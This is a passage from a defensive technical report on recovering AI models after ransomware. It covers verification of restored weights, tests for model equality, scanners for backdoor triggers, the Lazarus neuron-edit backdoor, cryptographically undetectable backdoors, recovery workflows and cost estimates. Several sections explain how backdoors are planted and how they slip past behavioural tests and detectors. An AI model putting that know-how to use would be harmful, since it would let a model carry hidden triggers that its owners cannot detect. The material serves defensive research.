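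Averaging would hide the backdoor even if the golden dataset contained some triggered images, because at least 19 of the 150 images would need the red square to push the average above the threshold. A rule that blocked the model for any single image with a very high divergence would need only one triggered image.

The false-alarm rate of 0.67% means that the backdoored model looked suspicious on one of 150 ordinary images. An alarm would have been justified because the model was backdoored. The experiment doesn't measure how often the gate would block a healthy model.

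The owner could set a better threshold by measuring healthy models. If the restored file is meant to be an exact copy, the only divergence should come from small numerical differences between machines, which the owner can measure in advance by running the trusted model several times on different hardware. With that threshold, an average of 0.024 would probably be high enough for the gate to block the model, even if nobody knew the trigger. If the owner has retrained the model, some divergence is normal, and the owner would need to train several clean models to see how much they differ from one another. This is affordable for a small classifier but not for a 70-billion-parameter language model.

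#### When an attacker controls the digests

Min and Kwak respond to the objection about digests by saying that an attacker may control the digests too. But an attacker with that much access might also change the golden dataset, the baseline or the program that compares them, and Min and Kwak acknowledge that BIPS assumes an untouched golden dataset. If the records for both checks are in locked storage, the digest is the stronger test of an exact copy because it covers every byte.

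BIPS is more useful when the bytes have changed for a good reason or when the fault is outside the model file. For example, a restored model might have the correct weights but run with the wrong tokenizer or an outdated safety filter. If the manifest doesn't cover those files, its digests will all match, but a few dozen prompts would probably reveal the problem.

### Why a little damage can ruin a model

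Some weights matter far more than others. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) took five language models and set to zero a few individual weights that earlier researchers had identified as critical. Perplexity rose from 9.59 to 42,024 in OLMo-7B and by a factor of 3,663 in the smaller OLMo-1B.

Choosing the largest weights in five other models had no measurable effect, so size alone doesn't make a weight critical. Subramanian and colleagues found that the effect depends on unusually large signals inside the model. The same nine weights produced the largest signals for each of the 1,000 texts they ran through OLMo-1B.

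Random damage would probably miss such a small group. If TinyLlama also has about nine critical weights, adding noise to a random 0.1% of its weights has less than a 1% chance of hitting a critical one. The collapse in Min and Kwak's experiment therefore more likely came from the combined effect of 1.1 million noisy weights.

A multiple-choice test can understate how badly a model is damaged. The change that raised OLMo-7B's perplexity more than 4,000-fold lowered its accuracy on a set of four-choice science questions only from 73.3% to 60.5%. The model had become very bad at predicting text, but it could still often rank the right answer above three wrong ones. An owner who used only this kind of test might think the model was slightly worse and put it back into service. The golden dataset should therefore also include text for measuring perplexity and some requests that need long answers.

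### How many test inputs are enough?

Suppose a fault affects a share *f* of the inputs that users send. If the owner tests *n* inputs chosen at random from real use, the chance that at least one reveals the fault is

$$1 - (1 - f)^n$$

For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*f*.

| Share of inputs affected | Test inputs needed for a 95% chance of seeing the fault |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
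| 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 |

By the same formula, five prompts have a 95% chance of revealing a fault only if it affects at least 45% of inputs. For the same chance, the fault must affect at least 14% of inputs with twenty prompts, or 2% with 150 images. The TinyLlama test worked with five prompts because the damage affected everything the model did.

The formula also assumes that the test reliably detects wrong answers. This is easy for a classifier with known labels. To check a language model's long answers, the owner needs a reliable way to score them or a record of the original model's probabilities.

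Testing with a large golden dataset costs little, so cost isn't a good reason to use a tiny one. Min and Kwak estimate that their checks take a few seconds at most and cost less than a cent. In the running example, reading a token takes about two operations per parameter, so processing 30,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about 2.1 × 10¹⁸ operations. That would cost about $4.40 at the processor speed and price assumed earlier for training. Generating text uses processors less efficiently, but even at 20 times that cost, the test would come to less than $100.

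Testing a restored model on more inputs doesn't help much in finding a deliberate trigger. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) gives the example of a small language model that answers questions about capital cities. The model normally corrects a user who suggests a wrong answer. After someone poisons its training data, it agrees with the wrong answer whenever the prompt begins with "Quartz ledger:". Real users would almost never type that phrase, so a random sample of their requests is unlikely to contain it. Measuring accuracy on ordinary questions wouldn't reveal the backdoor either, because a successful backdoor leaves that accuracy unchanged.

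### Testing whether two models are the same

Even if the test inputs never activate a backdoor, the tampering that created it may have slightly changed the model's other answers. Statistical tests can check for such changes, and some of them, unlike BIPS, have a known false-alarm rate.

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test for customers who use a model over the internet and want to know whether the provider has changed it. The customer collects several answers to each prompt from both the original model and the suspect one. The test compares pairs of answers token by token and counts the positions where they match. If answers from the same model match each other noticeably more often than they match answers from the other model, the two models probably differ. To check whether chance could explain the gap, the test can shuffle the answers between the two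 groups many times and calculate how often a gap this large appears.

With 25 prompts, ten answers to each and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the test typically detected a change 77.4% of the time. The changes included compressing the weights and adding a hidden watermark to the model's output. The test detected fine-tuning more than half the time after only 42 training steps. In one case Gao and colleagues fine-tuned the model on computer code but tested it on passages from Wikipedia, so the test prompts didn't have to resemble the fine-tuning data.

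This test suits recovery well because it needs only saved answers from the original model, not a working copy. *DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative that needs a trusted working copy. For each prompt, the tester takes one answer from the suspect model and about 100 from the trusted copy, then ranks the suspect's answer among them by the trusted copy's probabilities. If the models are the same, all ranks should be equally common. An owner whose only trusted copy is too old to use could still run the *DiFR* test on that version.

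Owners can detect changes in a model better than outside customers can because they can see its exact probabilities. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) reports that sending a single token and recording the probabilities for the next one was enough to detect a single step of fine-tuning. An owner could save these probabilities for every prompt in the golden dataset. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) addresses the case where customers see only the model's answers. Its method also uses just the first token of each answer, and combines several prompts to improve the result.

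A model's answers can change without tampering. When Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Compression, which providers often use to save money, can change a model's answers, and so can software settings. After an attack, the owner should first run the restored model with the same software, number format and settings as the baseline. If that isn't possible, the owner has to decide how much of the difference the new setup can explain.

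An attacker could also try to keep these side effects small. The fine-tuning tests show that careless changes leave traces, but a backdoor can be much more precise than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Scanning for a backdoor

Scanners try to find a backdoor's trigger. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi et al., 2026) describes a scanner that needs no trusted copy of the model and no knowledge of what the backdoor does. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorize some of their training data, including the poisoned examples that created the backdoor.

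The scanner first gives the model only the formatting that normally comes just before a user's message, using 510 different text-generation settings. The model often responds by reproducing poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner then looks for recurring pieces of text and treats them as candidate triggers. Finally, it puts each candidate in front of ordinary prompts and measures three signs of a trigger: the model processes the candidate almost separately from the rest of the prompt, its answers become much more predictable, and they differ sharply from its normal answers.

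The scanner doesn't have to find the exact trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that part of a trigger often activated the backdoor too. In the smallest model they tested this way, a single token from a five-token trigger did so about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that made a model give a fixed response, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, because a scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of raising no false alarms on 13. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most, but not all, of the six models.

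The largest model in these tests had 14 billion parameters, a fifth the size of the running example. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) also warns that the scanner may miss some kinds of trigger and shouldn't be the only defence.

Memorization may be less helpful when the trigger is a topic or a style of writing instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose backdoor responded to users who seemed obsessed with Harry Potter. Only one of 512 freely generated texts was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This suggests that an owner can't expect a few hundred random samples to reveal a backdoor, but it didn't test Bullwinkel and colleagues' whole scanner, which uses special formatting and many more settings to draw out memorized text.

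*ToxScreen* (Hughes, Xing and colleagues, 2026) tested other search methods on about 800 backdoored models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. The defender knew what kind of bad behaviour to look for, but had no training data or trusted copy of the model. Three methods that gradually adjusted a prompt to produce the bad behaviour never found a planted trigger, and instead found general-purpose ways to bypass the model's safety training.

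Hughes and colleagues got much better results with a simpler method. They tried about 24,000 random tokens and ranked them by how often each produced the bad behaviour. The planted trigger ranked clearly above the others wherever the backdoor was effective. This shows that a defender can recognise a trigger after trying it, but because the researchers had added the trigger to the list, it doesn't show that a defender would think to try it.

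Trying every possible phrase quickly becomes impractical. Testing 24,000 single tokens on 150 prompts each takes 3.6 million runs, and testing every pair of those tokens would take about 86 billion.

Qin, Hua and colleagues started with a known bad behaviour and tried to find the meaningful trigger that caused it, such as a statement that the year is 2028. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings. This is discouraging for an owner facing integrity extortion, who may not know what the bad behaviour is.

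### Lazarus

*Lazare, veni foras* (Zeng, Severi and colleagues, November 2026) showed that an attacker who can write to a model file can add a backdoor without retraining the model. The method, Lazarus, changes the weights of fewer than ten neurons that normally have almost no effect on the output. When the trigger appears, these neurons make the model produce a short command chosen by the attacker. If the model is running as an agent with computer access, it may then carry out the command.

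Changing seven neurons in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Terminal-8B made the model predict the attacker's command in at least 98.8% of test cases with the trigger and in none without it. The attack was less reliable on Qwen3.6-27B, where the success rate was 83.7% with the full set of training examples and 51% with only 23 examples. Zeng and colleagues mostly measured the model's predictions at each point in recorded sessions, so a complete attack may succeed at a different rate.

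A loose behavioural test would almost certainly miss the change. With the full set of examples, the mean KL divergence on ordinary inputs was 0.0022 for Nemotron and 0.0024 for Qwen. Jensen–Shannon divergence is usually smaller than KL divergence for such slight changes, so both models would be far below the threshold of about 0.1 in Min and Kwak's CIFAR-10 experiment. Ordinary benchmarks wouldn't help much to detect it either. The original Qwen model completed 41 of 88 computer tasks and each edited version completed 37, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

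A test designed for exact copies might do better, because the expected divergence is close to zero when the restored model runs on the same hardware and software as the baseline. A divergence of 0.002 may then be large enough to detect, though Zeng and colleagues didn't test this. A digest of the weights from before the attack would show whether the restored copy is identical.

The owner can also compare the weights with an older trusted version. Fine-tuning usually makes small changes to many weights, while Lazarus makes large changes to a few, so the comparison could reveal the edit even if the newer model has no digest of its own.

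Without a trusted version, the owner has to look for unusual weights. Zeng and colleagues built a detector that combines five measurements of the neurons in one layer, including how strongly each neuron can affect the output. It identified 32 of 35 edited models and wrongly flagged 3 of 31 clean ones. If one in 20 suspect models contained such an edit, only about a third of the detector's alarms would be correct. The edited test models were variants of the three models used to build the detector, so it may do worse on other models or kinds of edit.

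Zeng and colleagues also had two AI models inspect 114 edited and 103 clean models, with up to two hours for each. GPT-6 Astra identified 73% of the edited models and wrongly flagged one clean model, but it reached no verdict on the other 102 clean models. Claude Opus 5.5 identified 56% of the edited models and cleared 93% of the clean ones. But it also cleared 47 edited models, so about a third of the models it called clean contained a backdoor. If either AI model flags a restored model, the owner has a strong reason to investigate, but neither can give the owner much confidence that a model is safe.

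### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Testing has a mathematical limit, although better scanners may find more backdoors. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that an attacker can add to any classifier a backdoor that nobody can find efficiently by testing inputs. Even a tester who can query both the original and the altered model, as many times as realistic computing time allows, has almost no chance of finding a single input on which the two disagree.

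The altered model in effect checks whether small details of an input contain a valid digital signature, and changes its answer if they do. Finding such an input without the secret key would mean forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank's loan classifier. An attacker with the key could get a loan approved by changing the last few digits of the requested amount, and the bank would find nothing wrong when it tested the model.

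A golden dataset of any practical size would therefore fail to detect this backdoor, and so would a statistical comparison of the two models' answers. The proof assumes that the tester can see only the answers, so inspecting the weights might still reveal the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for two simple kinds of model that use random features, nobody can efficiently tell a backdoored model from a clean one, even with all the weights and training data. They did not prove this for modern language models.

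The owner can't count on a little more training to remove such a backdoor either, because Goldwasser and colleagues showed that the signature-based backdoor can survive further training by gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights. Adding random noise to each input can sometimes stop a backdoor from working, but only if the owner knows roughly how large a change the attacker makes to the input, and an attacker who knows about the noise can plan around it.

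If the restored model's digest matches one recorded before the intruder arrived, that rules out tampering by that intruder without a search for a trigger. If no such digest exists and the model makes important decisions, passing every behavioural test isn't enough to restore full trust. The owner has to choose between going back to an older verified version, retraining from data and code they trust, and keeping the model away from decisions and systems where a hidden fault could do serious harm.

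## How do the stages fit together as one lifecycle?

Each stage of protection depends on what an earlier stage produced. Min and Kwak claim that early detection and verification after recovery form one continuous process that runs before, during and after an attack. The goal is sensible, but they specify only the first and last steps. Algorithm 2 raises an alert, suspends writes and isolates the model's files. Algorithm 1 tests a model after someone has restored it. Min and Kwak say they don't propose a specific recovery algorithm, so the owner has to work out how to remove the intruder and which copy to restore.

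The paper also describes two different responses to an alert. In the text, the alert level rises in stages, but Algorithm 2 suspends writes and isolates the files at the first alert. Treating "suspected" and "suspended" as separate states removes the conflict.

### From normal service and back again

The table fills in the missing steps as a state diagram, which shows a system's possible states and what moves it from one to the next.

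| Change of state | Condition | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Normal to suspected | One weak sign, such as a burst of writes at an odd time | Software |
| Suspected to normal | No second sign appears, and finished checkpoints still match their digests | Engineer on call |
| Suspected to suspended | A second weak sign or one strong one, such as a changed decoy file | Software, under rules the incident commander approved in advance |
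| Suspended to normal | The engineer traces the alert to legitimate work | Engineer on call |
| Suspended to isolated | Evidence of an intruder, or no innocent explanation within a few minutes | Software for one machine, the incident commander for a whole cluster |
| Isolated to restoring | The intruder can't reach the machines that will receive the files, and investigators can name a copy from before the intrusion | Incident commander |
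| Restoring to under test | Every file matches the manifest of the chosen copy | Recovery engineer |
| Under test to limited service | The model passes its behavioural tests | The model's owner |
| Limited service to normal | The supporting systems are back, and a set period passes without new signs of trouble | Incident commander and the model's owner |

A strong sign of an attack can move the system straight from "normal" to "suspended". A model goes back to "restoring", with an older copy, if it fails its tests or if investigators find an earlier trace of the intruder while it is in limited service. Different parts of the system can be in different states, so a released model may be serving customers while the training cluster is still isolated.

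Owners need to settle the last two decisions in advance. The Coalition for Secure AI asks for leadership approval at key stages of recovery. Its chart of roles lists who takes a model offline, but not who brings it back online.

Research on factories helps to define limited service. *From Backup Restoration to Minimum Viable Factory Recovery* (Chiu, 2026) reviews how manufacturers recover from ransomware and proposes restarting with the smallest useful job that the factory can do safely. The factory needs to wait only until everything that job depends on is available, trusted, supported by evidence and approved for use.

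By this rule, a service that summarizes documents needs its weights, tokenizer, safety filter, clean servers and a working login system. It doesn't need the training cluster, so it could return days earlier. Chiu also wants the organization to state which workarounds it allows, who may use them and when they expire. Without an end date, limited service could become permanent before anyone finishes the remaining checks.

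Min and Kwak would allow restricted service during verification. Testing the model on the golden dataset before that service starts is safer and causes little delay. Restricted service can then run during slower checks, such as scanning for backdoors.

### What each stage passes on

The detail in an alert determines how much the storage system has to block. A detector that monitors file events can identify the file and the account, so the storage system can block only those. A detector that monitors only numbered disk locations may be the fastest, but it may not be able to identify which model is under attack. The storage system may then have to block the whole volume, which causes a wider interruption.

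Investigators then look for the intruder's first trace, which limits the choice of restore point. The copy chosen determines how much testing the model needs. If the copy's digest was recorded before the first trace, a short test for the wrong tokenizer or filter is enough. Otherwise, the owner also needs to look for deliberate changes.

The behavioural baseline supplies the expected answers for these tests, together with a record of the model version, software and settings that produced them.

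The owner should then use the verdict to correct the detector, but Min and Kwak's algorithms have no step for this. Algorithm 1 returns only "approve" or "block", and Algorithm 2 takes its thresholds as fixed inputs. The owner could add the step by recording the disk activity behind each alert and the investigation's findings.

At the rates assumed earlier, this record would contain about 730 false alarms for every real attack, so almost every correction would make the detector less sensitive. Drills with a harmless program that imitates ransomware would show whether the detector still notices an attack. An intruder could also cause false alarms on purpose to make the owner raise the thresholds, so the owner should check the affected files against their digests before recording an alert as false.

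### How one stage can undermine the next

A false alarm does more damage if it starts a restoration as well as a pause. *Hardware-Assisted Multi-Stage Ransomware Detection with Adaptive Machine Learning* describes a system with two monitors, one that counts processor events and a slower one that records a program's activity in detail. If the monitors disagree, the system still restores recently changed files from backup. On a training cluster, this could undo part of a legitimate checkpoint save. Quarantining the new files until someone has examined them would avoid this.

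A late alert can leave a team with no good checkpoint to restore. If the team saves every two hours and keeps only 12 checkpoints, corrupted saves replace every good one within 24 hours. Locked storage would keep the older copies, but the team would still have to work out which checkpoint was corrupted first.

The hardware-assisted system has a similar weakness. It deletes its temporary backups when the detector classifies a program as harmless, so if the detector misses an attack, the system deletes the copies that could have repaired the damage. *Towards Low-Latency and Adaptive Ransomware Detection Using Contrastive Learning* (2025) describes the same practice. Backups of model files should expire on a fixed date, regardless of the detector's result.

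The owner can lose the baseline in the attack if it is stored on the training cluster. The weights may still be recoverable, but the owner would have no record of how the model answered before the attack. An older verified release can supply a substitute baseline, although its answers will differ wherever developers have since changed the model.

The gate may also block a healthy model if the baseline is out of date, for example if developers approved a stricter refusal policy last week but the baseline is a month old. Min and Kwak's proposal to update the golden dataset with each approved change deals with this case, but recovery can change the model's outputs too. The owner may have to patch the model server to keep the intruder out, and the new software may produce slightly different probabilities. The owner can run a copy with a trusted digest on the patched server and record a new baseline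 there. Without a new baseline, staff may get used to overriding the gate.

### What one attack costs

The total loss from an attack has three parts:

$$L = c_{\text{work}}\,t_{\text{lost}} + c_{\text{down}}\,(t_{\text{contain}} + t_{\text{restore}} + t_{\text{test}}) + H$$

The first part is the cost of repeating the work done since the restore point, and the second is the cost of downtime during containment, restoration and testing. *H* is the harm from putting a bad model back into service, which is zero if the model is sound. An owner with several systems adds up their downtime.

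Suppose the owner of the running example serves a released version to customers and is 30 days into training the next one. The example uses these assumptions:

- The training cluster has 2,048 processors and costs $6,144 an hour, even when idle.
- An hour offline costs the customer service $5,000, and an hour of limited service costs $2,500.
- The run saves every two hours and sends each checkpoint to locked storage, along with its digest. The live storage holds the last 12 checkpoints.
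- Investigators need 48 hours to find and close the intruder's way in.

The intruder enters through a web tool and leaves a trace in the logs. Half an hour later, just before the next checkpoint is saved, ransomware encrypts the start of every checkpoint file. At the speed Splunk measured for LockBit, this takes under three seconds for all 768 files, and the alert comes about two seconds too late to protect them.

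| Time after the alert | Training run | Customer service |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Suspended: the storage system blocks writes and takes a snapshot | Normal: the model runs from memory |
| 4 minutes | Isolated: software disconnects the cluster and revokes credentials | Isolated: the service goes offline |
| 4 hours | Isolated | Restoring: engineers copy the released weights to new machines |
| 5 hours | Isolated | Under test |
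| 6 hours | Isolated | Limited service |
| 48 hours | Restoring: engineers rebuild the cluster and load the last locked checkpoint | Limited service |
| 53 hours | Under test | Limited service |
| 54 hours | Normal | Normal |

The released model can leave isolation early because its digest was recorded months ago and the intruder never had access to the new machines. The training run has to wait for the investigation, but it loses only two hours of work because its last locked checkpoint was saved before the intruder's first trace.

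| Part of the loss | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training | 2 hours × $6,144 | $12,288 |
| Idle cluster | 54 hours × $6,144 | $331,776 |
| Customer service | 6 hours × $5,000 + 48 hours × $2,500 | $150,000 |
| Harm from a bad model | None | $0 |
| Total | | $494,064 |

About 60% of the total cost comes from the cluster sitting idle during the 48-hour investigation. The next table shows the same attack with a different stage missing each time.

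| Missing stage | What happens instead | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Locked copies | The training run starts again from the beginning | At least +$4.4 million |
| Dating the intrusion | The owner goes back 14 days to be safe | +$2.05 million |
| Isolation | The intruder encrypts the restored system, and the owner repeats the whole recovery | About +$482,000 |
| Automatic alert and containment | Staff take 16 hours to contain the attack, with both systems down | +$178,000 |
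| Limited service | Customers wait the full 54 hours | +$120,000 |
| Behavioural testing | Both systems return an hour sooner | −$11,000 if the model is sound |

Locked copies matter most, followed by logs good enough to date the intrusion. Testing the restored model can be worthwhile even when a fault is unlikely. If serving a faulty model would cause $2 million of harm, the test is worth its cost whenever the chance of a fault that it would catch is above about 0.6%.

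The automatic write block saved none of the checkpoints here, but it would work much better against ransomware that encrypts whole files. At 2 GB per second, such ransomware would damage only about 10 GB, or one or two checkpoint files, before the alert. An owner without locked copies would then lose a few hours of training instead of 30 days.

The order also depends on the size of the training run. On eight processors that together cost $24 an hour, going back 14 days adds only about $8,000, while doing without limited service still adds $120,000. A locked copy of the released model remains valuable because Clark estimates that rebuilding a fine-tuned business model costs $75,000 to $500,000.

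### Tests and real recoveries

Published tests of the whole lifecycle are hard to find. Min and Kwak's experiments cover only the final gate. The hardware-assisted system is designed to cover more stages by isolating a suspicious program, examining it, stopping it and restoring the files. Its paper reports 91.9% detection accuracy, but not how many files the system recovered or how long recovery took.

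Even its detection time is uncertain. The paper first gives an average of 2.8 seconds for the finished system, but a later comparison gives 4.15 seconds for that system and 2.8 seconds for a version that runs the detailed monitor all the time. If ransomware encrypts 2 GB per second, the difference is about 2.7 GB of encrypted data.

Chiu proposes measures that would suit a full test, including the time until limited production resumes and the number of contaminated copies that responders mistake for clean ones. Chiu doesn't provide a ready-made benchmark, and one for AI would also need to measure how the restored model behaves.

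Attacks on academic supercomputers in May 2020 provide some evidence of how long recovery takes. The attackers didn't use ransomware, but the operators had to isolate large shared clusters and decide when to trust them again. In *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, Davenport (2026) describes leading the response at the University of Bath, whose cluster had 3,000 processor cores and 400 users.

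The technical decisions at Bath were quick. Davenport approved a temporary block on outgoing connections three minutes after the administrator recommended it. The next day, 47 minutes after the administrator first concluded that intruders had compromised the cluster, the team told users it was offline. Communication was slower. A colleague forwarded the first warning late at night under an uninformative subject line, and the team didn't start work on it until the following afternoon. Davenport later found that the email system was marking messages about the incident as spam.

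The cluster stayed offline for nine days. The team tried to rebuild it with a newer operating system but ran into technical problems, so they returned it to service with an updated version of the old one. They still didn't know which flaw had given the intruders full control, so under the state diagram above, the cluster would not have been ready to leave isolation. An owner in this position might have to accept some risk, but should record who accepted it and keep the system in limited service under closer monitoring.

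Other centres took at least as long. Duo's *Stolen credentials behind supercomputing attacks* reports that ARCHER, the UK's national supercomputer, returned after ten days, while two German machines were still offline after more than two weeks. By contrast, Purdue RCAC's *All Clusters & Services Restored* (2026) reports that the university's research clusters returned about a day after a power cut. Engineers kept one cluster offline about two hours longer than the rest for recovery and validation. The comparison is rough, but it suggests that investigating an intrusion and regaining trust takes much longer than restarting the machines.

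The investigation may therefore take longer than the 48 hours assumed in the example. If it took nine days, as long as the whole outage at Bath, the total loss would rise from $494,000 to about $1.95 million. Each extra hour costs $8,644, so an owner who already has locked copies would gain more from better logs to speed up the investigation than from a detector that is a few seconds faster.

Research groups can take even longer to recover from ransomware. Recovering from a 2020 attack on Michigan State University's physics and astronomy department cost more than $1 million, according to AVNetwork's *Michigan State ransomware attack showed need for connection between IT teams*. Trusted CI's *Research at Risk*, a case study of that attack, describes the damage as years of lost research.

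Drills would give an owner better figures than any of these cases. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends quarterly discussion exercises, along with practical drills that test recovery and measure response times. Its six sample playbooks cover threats such as data poisoning, prompt injection and the theft of cloud credentials, but not encrypted weights, so the owner would have to write that scenario. In a useful drill, the owner would encrypt a spare checkpoint in a closed test environment, then time every step until a restored copy passes its behavioural tests. The owner could put those times into the loss formula in place of the assumptions used here.

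## What would a comprehensive risk-management framework require?

A comprehensive framework would require the owner to assign responsibility for each stage of recovery, set limits on acceptable losses of work and time, and test whether it can stay within them. Existing frameworks cover much of this, but they leave the owner to settle several questions that matter for model weights, such as who may stop a training run and how to tell a clean checkpoint from an altered one.

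### RAID-AI

RAID-AI (Ransomware Assessment and Incident Defense Framework for AI Systems) is the closest thing to a ready-made framework. *New Framework Puts Ransomware Resilience for AI Systems in Focus* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Behnaz Karimi and Yuvaraj Govindarajulu developed it over two years and made it free to use online in October 2026. Both also help lead a project at OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance. OWASP's *AI Security References* lists their 2026 paper on ransomware attacks against AI systems.

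A security team using RAID-AI opens a web console and rates its own controls from zero to five. The general controls include recovery, staff training and the protection of sensitive data. The AI-specific ones cover areas such as data, tools and the environment where the model runs. The console turns the ratings into dashboards and a report that highlights weaknesses. Karimi recommends completing the ratings at a workshop with security managers, engineers and AI-security specialists. The team doesn't have to connect the company's systems or upload its documents.

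RAID-AI also links its controls to two sets of voluntary US guidance, CISA's Cybersecurity Performance Goals 2.0 and NIST's Cybersecurity Framework 2.0. The NIST framework sorts security work into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. For attacks, RAID-AI uses NIST's classification of attacks on machine learning and two catalogues of attackers' techniques from the research organization MITRE (ATT&CK for computer systems in general and ATLAS for AI). These links save work for a team that already follows one of the schemes, but a control that meets one scheme's standard may not meet another's, since two controls can cover the same topic and differ in strength.

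The main limitation is that users score themselves and nobody verifies the result. Even an honest team might give itself a high rating for multi-factor authentication that doesn't cover every account, or for backup jobs that report success after saving files that ransomware has already encrypted.

Averaging the ratings would make this worse. A team with nine controls at level five and locked backups at level zero averages 4.5 out of five, but one attack could destroy every model it owns. The lowest ratings are therefore more useful than the average. Ratings from different schemes aren't interchangeable either. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Security Maturity Model*, for example, has five levels and twelve categories, so its level three may not mean the same as level three in RAID-AI.

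Karimi's two examples of the threat are weaker than the ENCFORGE case because neither involves locked weights. One is a 2025 report about ransomware groups poisoning data, and the other is the alleged theft of models from Novo Nordisk.

### What the broader frameworks cover

Two NIST documents apply the Cybersecurity Framework to ransomware and AI respectively. NIST finalized the ransomware profile by Souppaya and colleagues in June 2026, but it contains nothing specific to AI models. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025) covers AI systems but is a preliminary draft. According to NIST's *Cyber SI Profile* page, the institute is still reviewing comments on the draft and now uses the term "Super Intelligence" in place of AI.

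The table compares these two profiles with the Coalition for Secure AI's incident-response framework on four points that determine whether an owner can recover a model.

| What recovery needs | Ransomware profile (Souppaya and colleagues) | Draft AI profile (Megas and colleagues) | AI incident framework (Coalition for Secure AI) | What the owner should add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immutable copies of weights | Immutable storage, and a copy the attacker can't reach, for data in general | Protected and tested backups of validated models, clean training data and configuration files | Secure backups of models and embeddings | A lock period, and cover for unfinished training runs |
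| Authority to suspend writes | Roles and authority settled before an attack | Standard containment methods, used quickly because AI-driven attacks can outpace people | An incident commander accountable for taking a model offline | Who may block writes, and for how long, without asking first |
| Choice of restore point | A check on each backup's integrity before use | Restoring, rolling back or retraining, depending on the damage | Rolling back to a secure version | How to decide which version is older than the intrusion |
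| Behavioural test before redeployment | None | A performance check for AI used in cyber defence, and standard practice for other AI systems | Tests of robustness and bias, with thresholds for performance and fairness | A comparison with answers recorded before the attack |

A team that follows the advice on backups literally could back up 140 GB of released weights and leave out the 980 GB checkpoint it needs to continue training the next version, because a "validated model version" is usually a finished model. Souppaya and colleagues also describe immutable storage as a way to stop a database from automatically overwriting old data. Preventing automatic overwriting wouldn't by itself stop an intruder with an administrator's password from deleting the data, so their separate advice to keep a copy out of the attacker's reach matters more.

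The draft AI profile (Megas et al.) recommends checking a restored model for leftover poisoning and confirming its accuracy, but lists this advice only under AI that defends computer networks. For securing AI systems in general, the same entry has the third of three priority levels and recommends only standard cybersecurity practice. This is an odd gap in behavioural testing, because a bank's loan model needs the check just as much as a model that looks for intruders. For all AI systems, the draft does recommend regularly testing backups and older models for signs of degradation.

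The coalition has the strongest advice on testing, but thresholds for performance and fairness could miss a well-made backdoor or a damaged safety filter.

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, publishes the AI Controls Matrix. Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security AI Controls Matrix Turns AI Governance Into Assessment Framework* (2026) counts 247 control objectives in 18 domains, with accompanying materials for assessment and audit. Bregkou's *AI Controls Matrix v1.1* (2026) lists model security as one of the domains. For RAID-AI users, the most useful addition is outside verification. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Implementation Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) recommends an assessment at least once a year and after significant changes. The assessors must be independent of the teams that develop and run the system. An owner could ask them to check the four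 points in the table by restoring a real checkpoint instead of reading a policy.

### Theft, destruction and alteration

A security commitment that covers only theft leaves two of the main threats open. When Anthropic introduced its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, for example, it said the security measures made model weights harder to steal. They included limits on how fast data could leave the systems holding the weights, which would do nothing against ENCFORGE because it encrypts files where they are. Tighter control over who can access the weights should help against both theft and encryption, provided it covers permission to change files as well as to read them.

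A business that uses a developer's hosted model should ask whether the developer keeps locked copies, how quickly it could restore one, and whether it would tell customers about an altered model. These questions could soon matter more. In Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Set to Revolutionize Ransomware Following "Stagnant" Few Years*, Bob McArdle, a cybercrime researcher at TrendAI, predicts that ransomware groups will threaten to tamper with the software that coordinates AI around a company's data. Although this is only a prediction, a framework should cover the threat because the defences take time to build.

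### Named owners and authority to halt

Each model, dataset and safety filter in the inventory needs a named owner and a deputy. Souppaya and colleagues stress that people must understand their authority before an attack because the pressure to restore the business will be extreme. The coalition recommends defining decision thresholds in advance and specifying who can disable a model or roll it back.

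A cost limit is a practical way to do this. In the running example, the company could let the on-call engineer stop all writes and leave the training cluster idle for up to two hours, which costs at most $12,288. Anything longer would need the incident commander's approval. Waiting for permission can cost much more, because ransomware could encrypt a whole checkpoint during a ten-minute phone call.

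Suppliers need to be part of this agreement. If a cloud company runs the storage, its staff may have to impose the block. Souppaya and colleagues recommend including suppliers in both planning and tests. The coalition makes model providers responsible for securing the systems that run the model, and their customers responsible for application-level filters and detecting incidents. The contract should also state who keeps a copy of a customer's fine-tuned adapter, because that division doesn't cover it.

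Naming people in the response plan also exposes them to threats. CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* cites a survey of 1,200 IT and security professionals by the security company Semperis. More than a third of the victims reported psychological or physical threats against employees. The plan should therefore circulate only to a limited group, and decisions about a ransom shouldn't depend on one person whom an attacker can intimidate.

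### Targets for recovery

A recovery-point target sets how much recent work the owner is prepared to lose, and a recovery-time target sets how long a system may stay down. Both need different values for different systems and kinds of attack.

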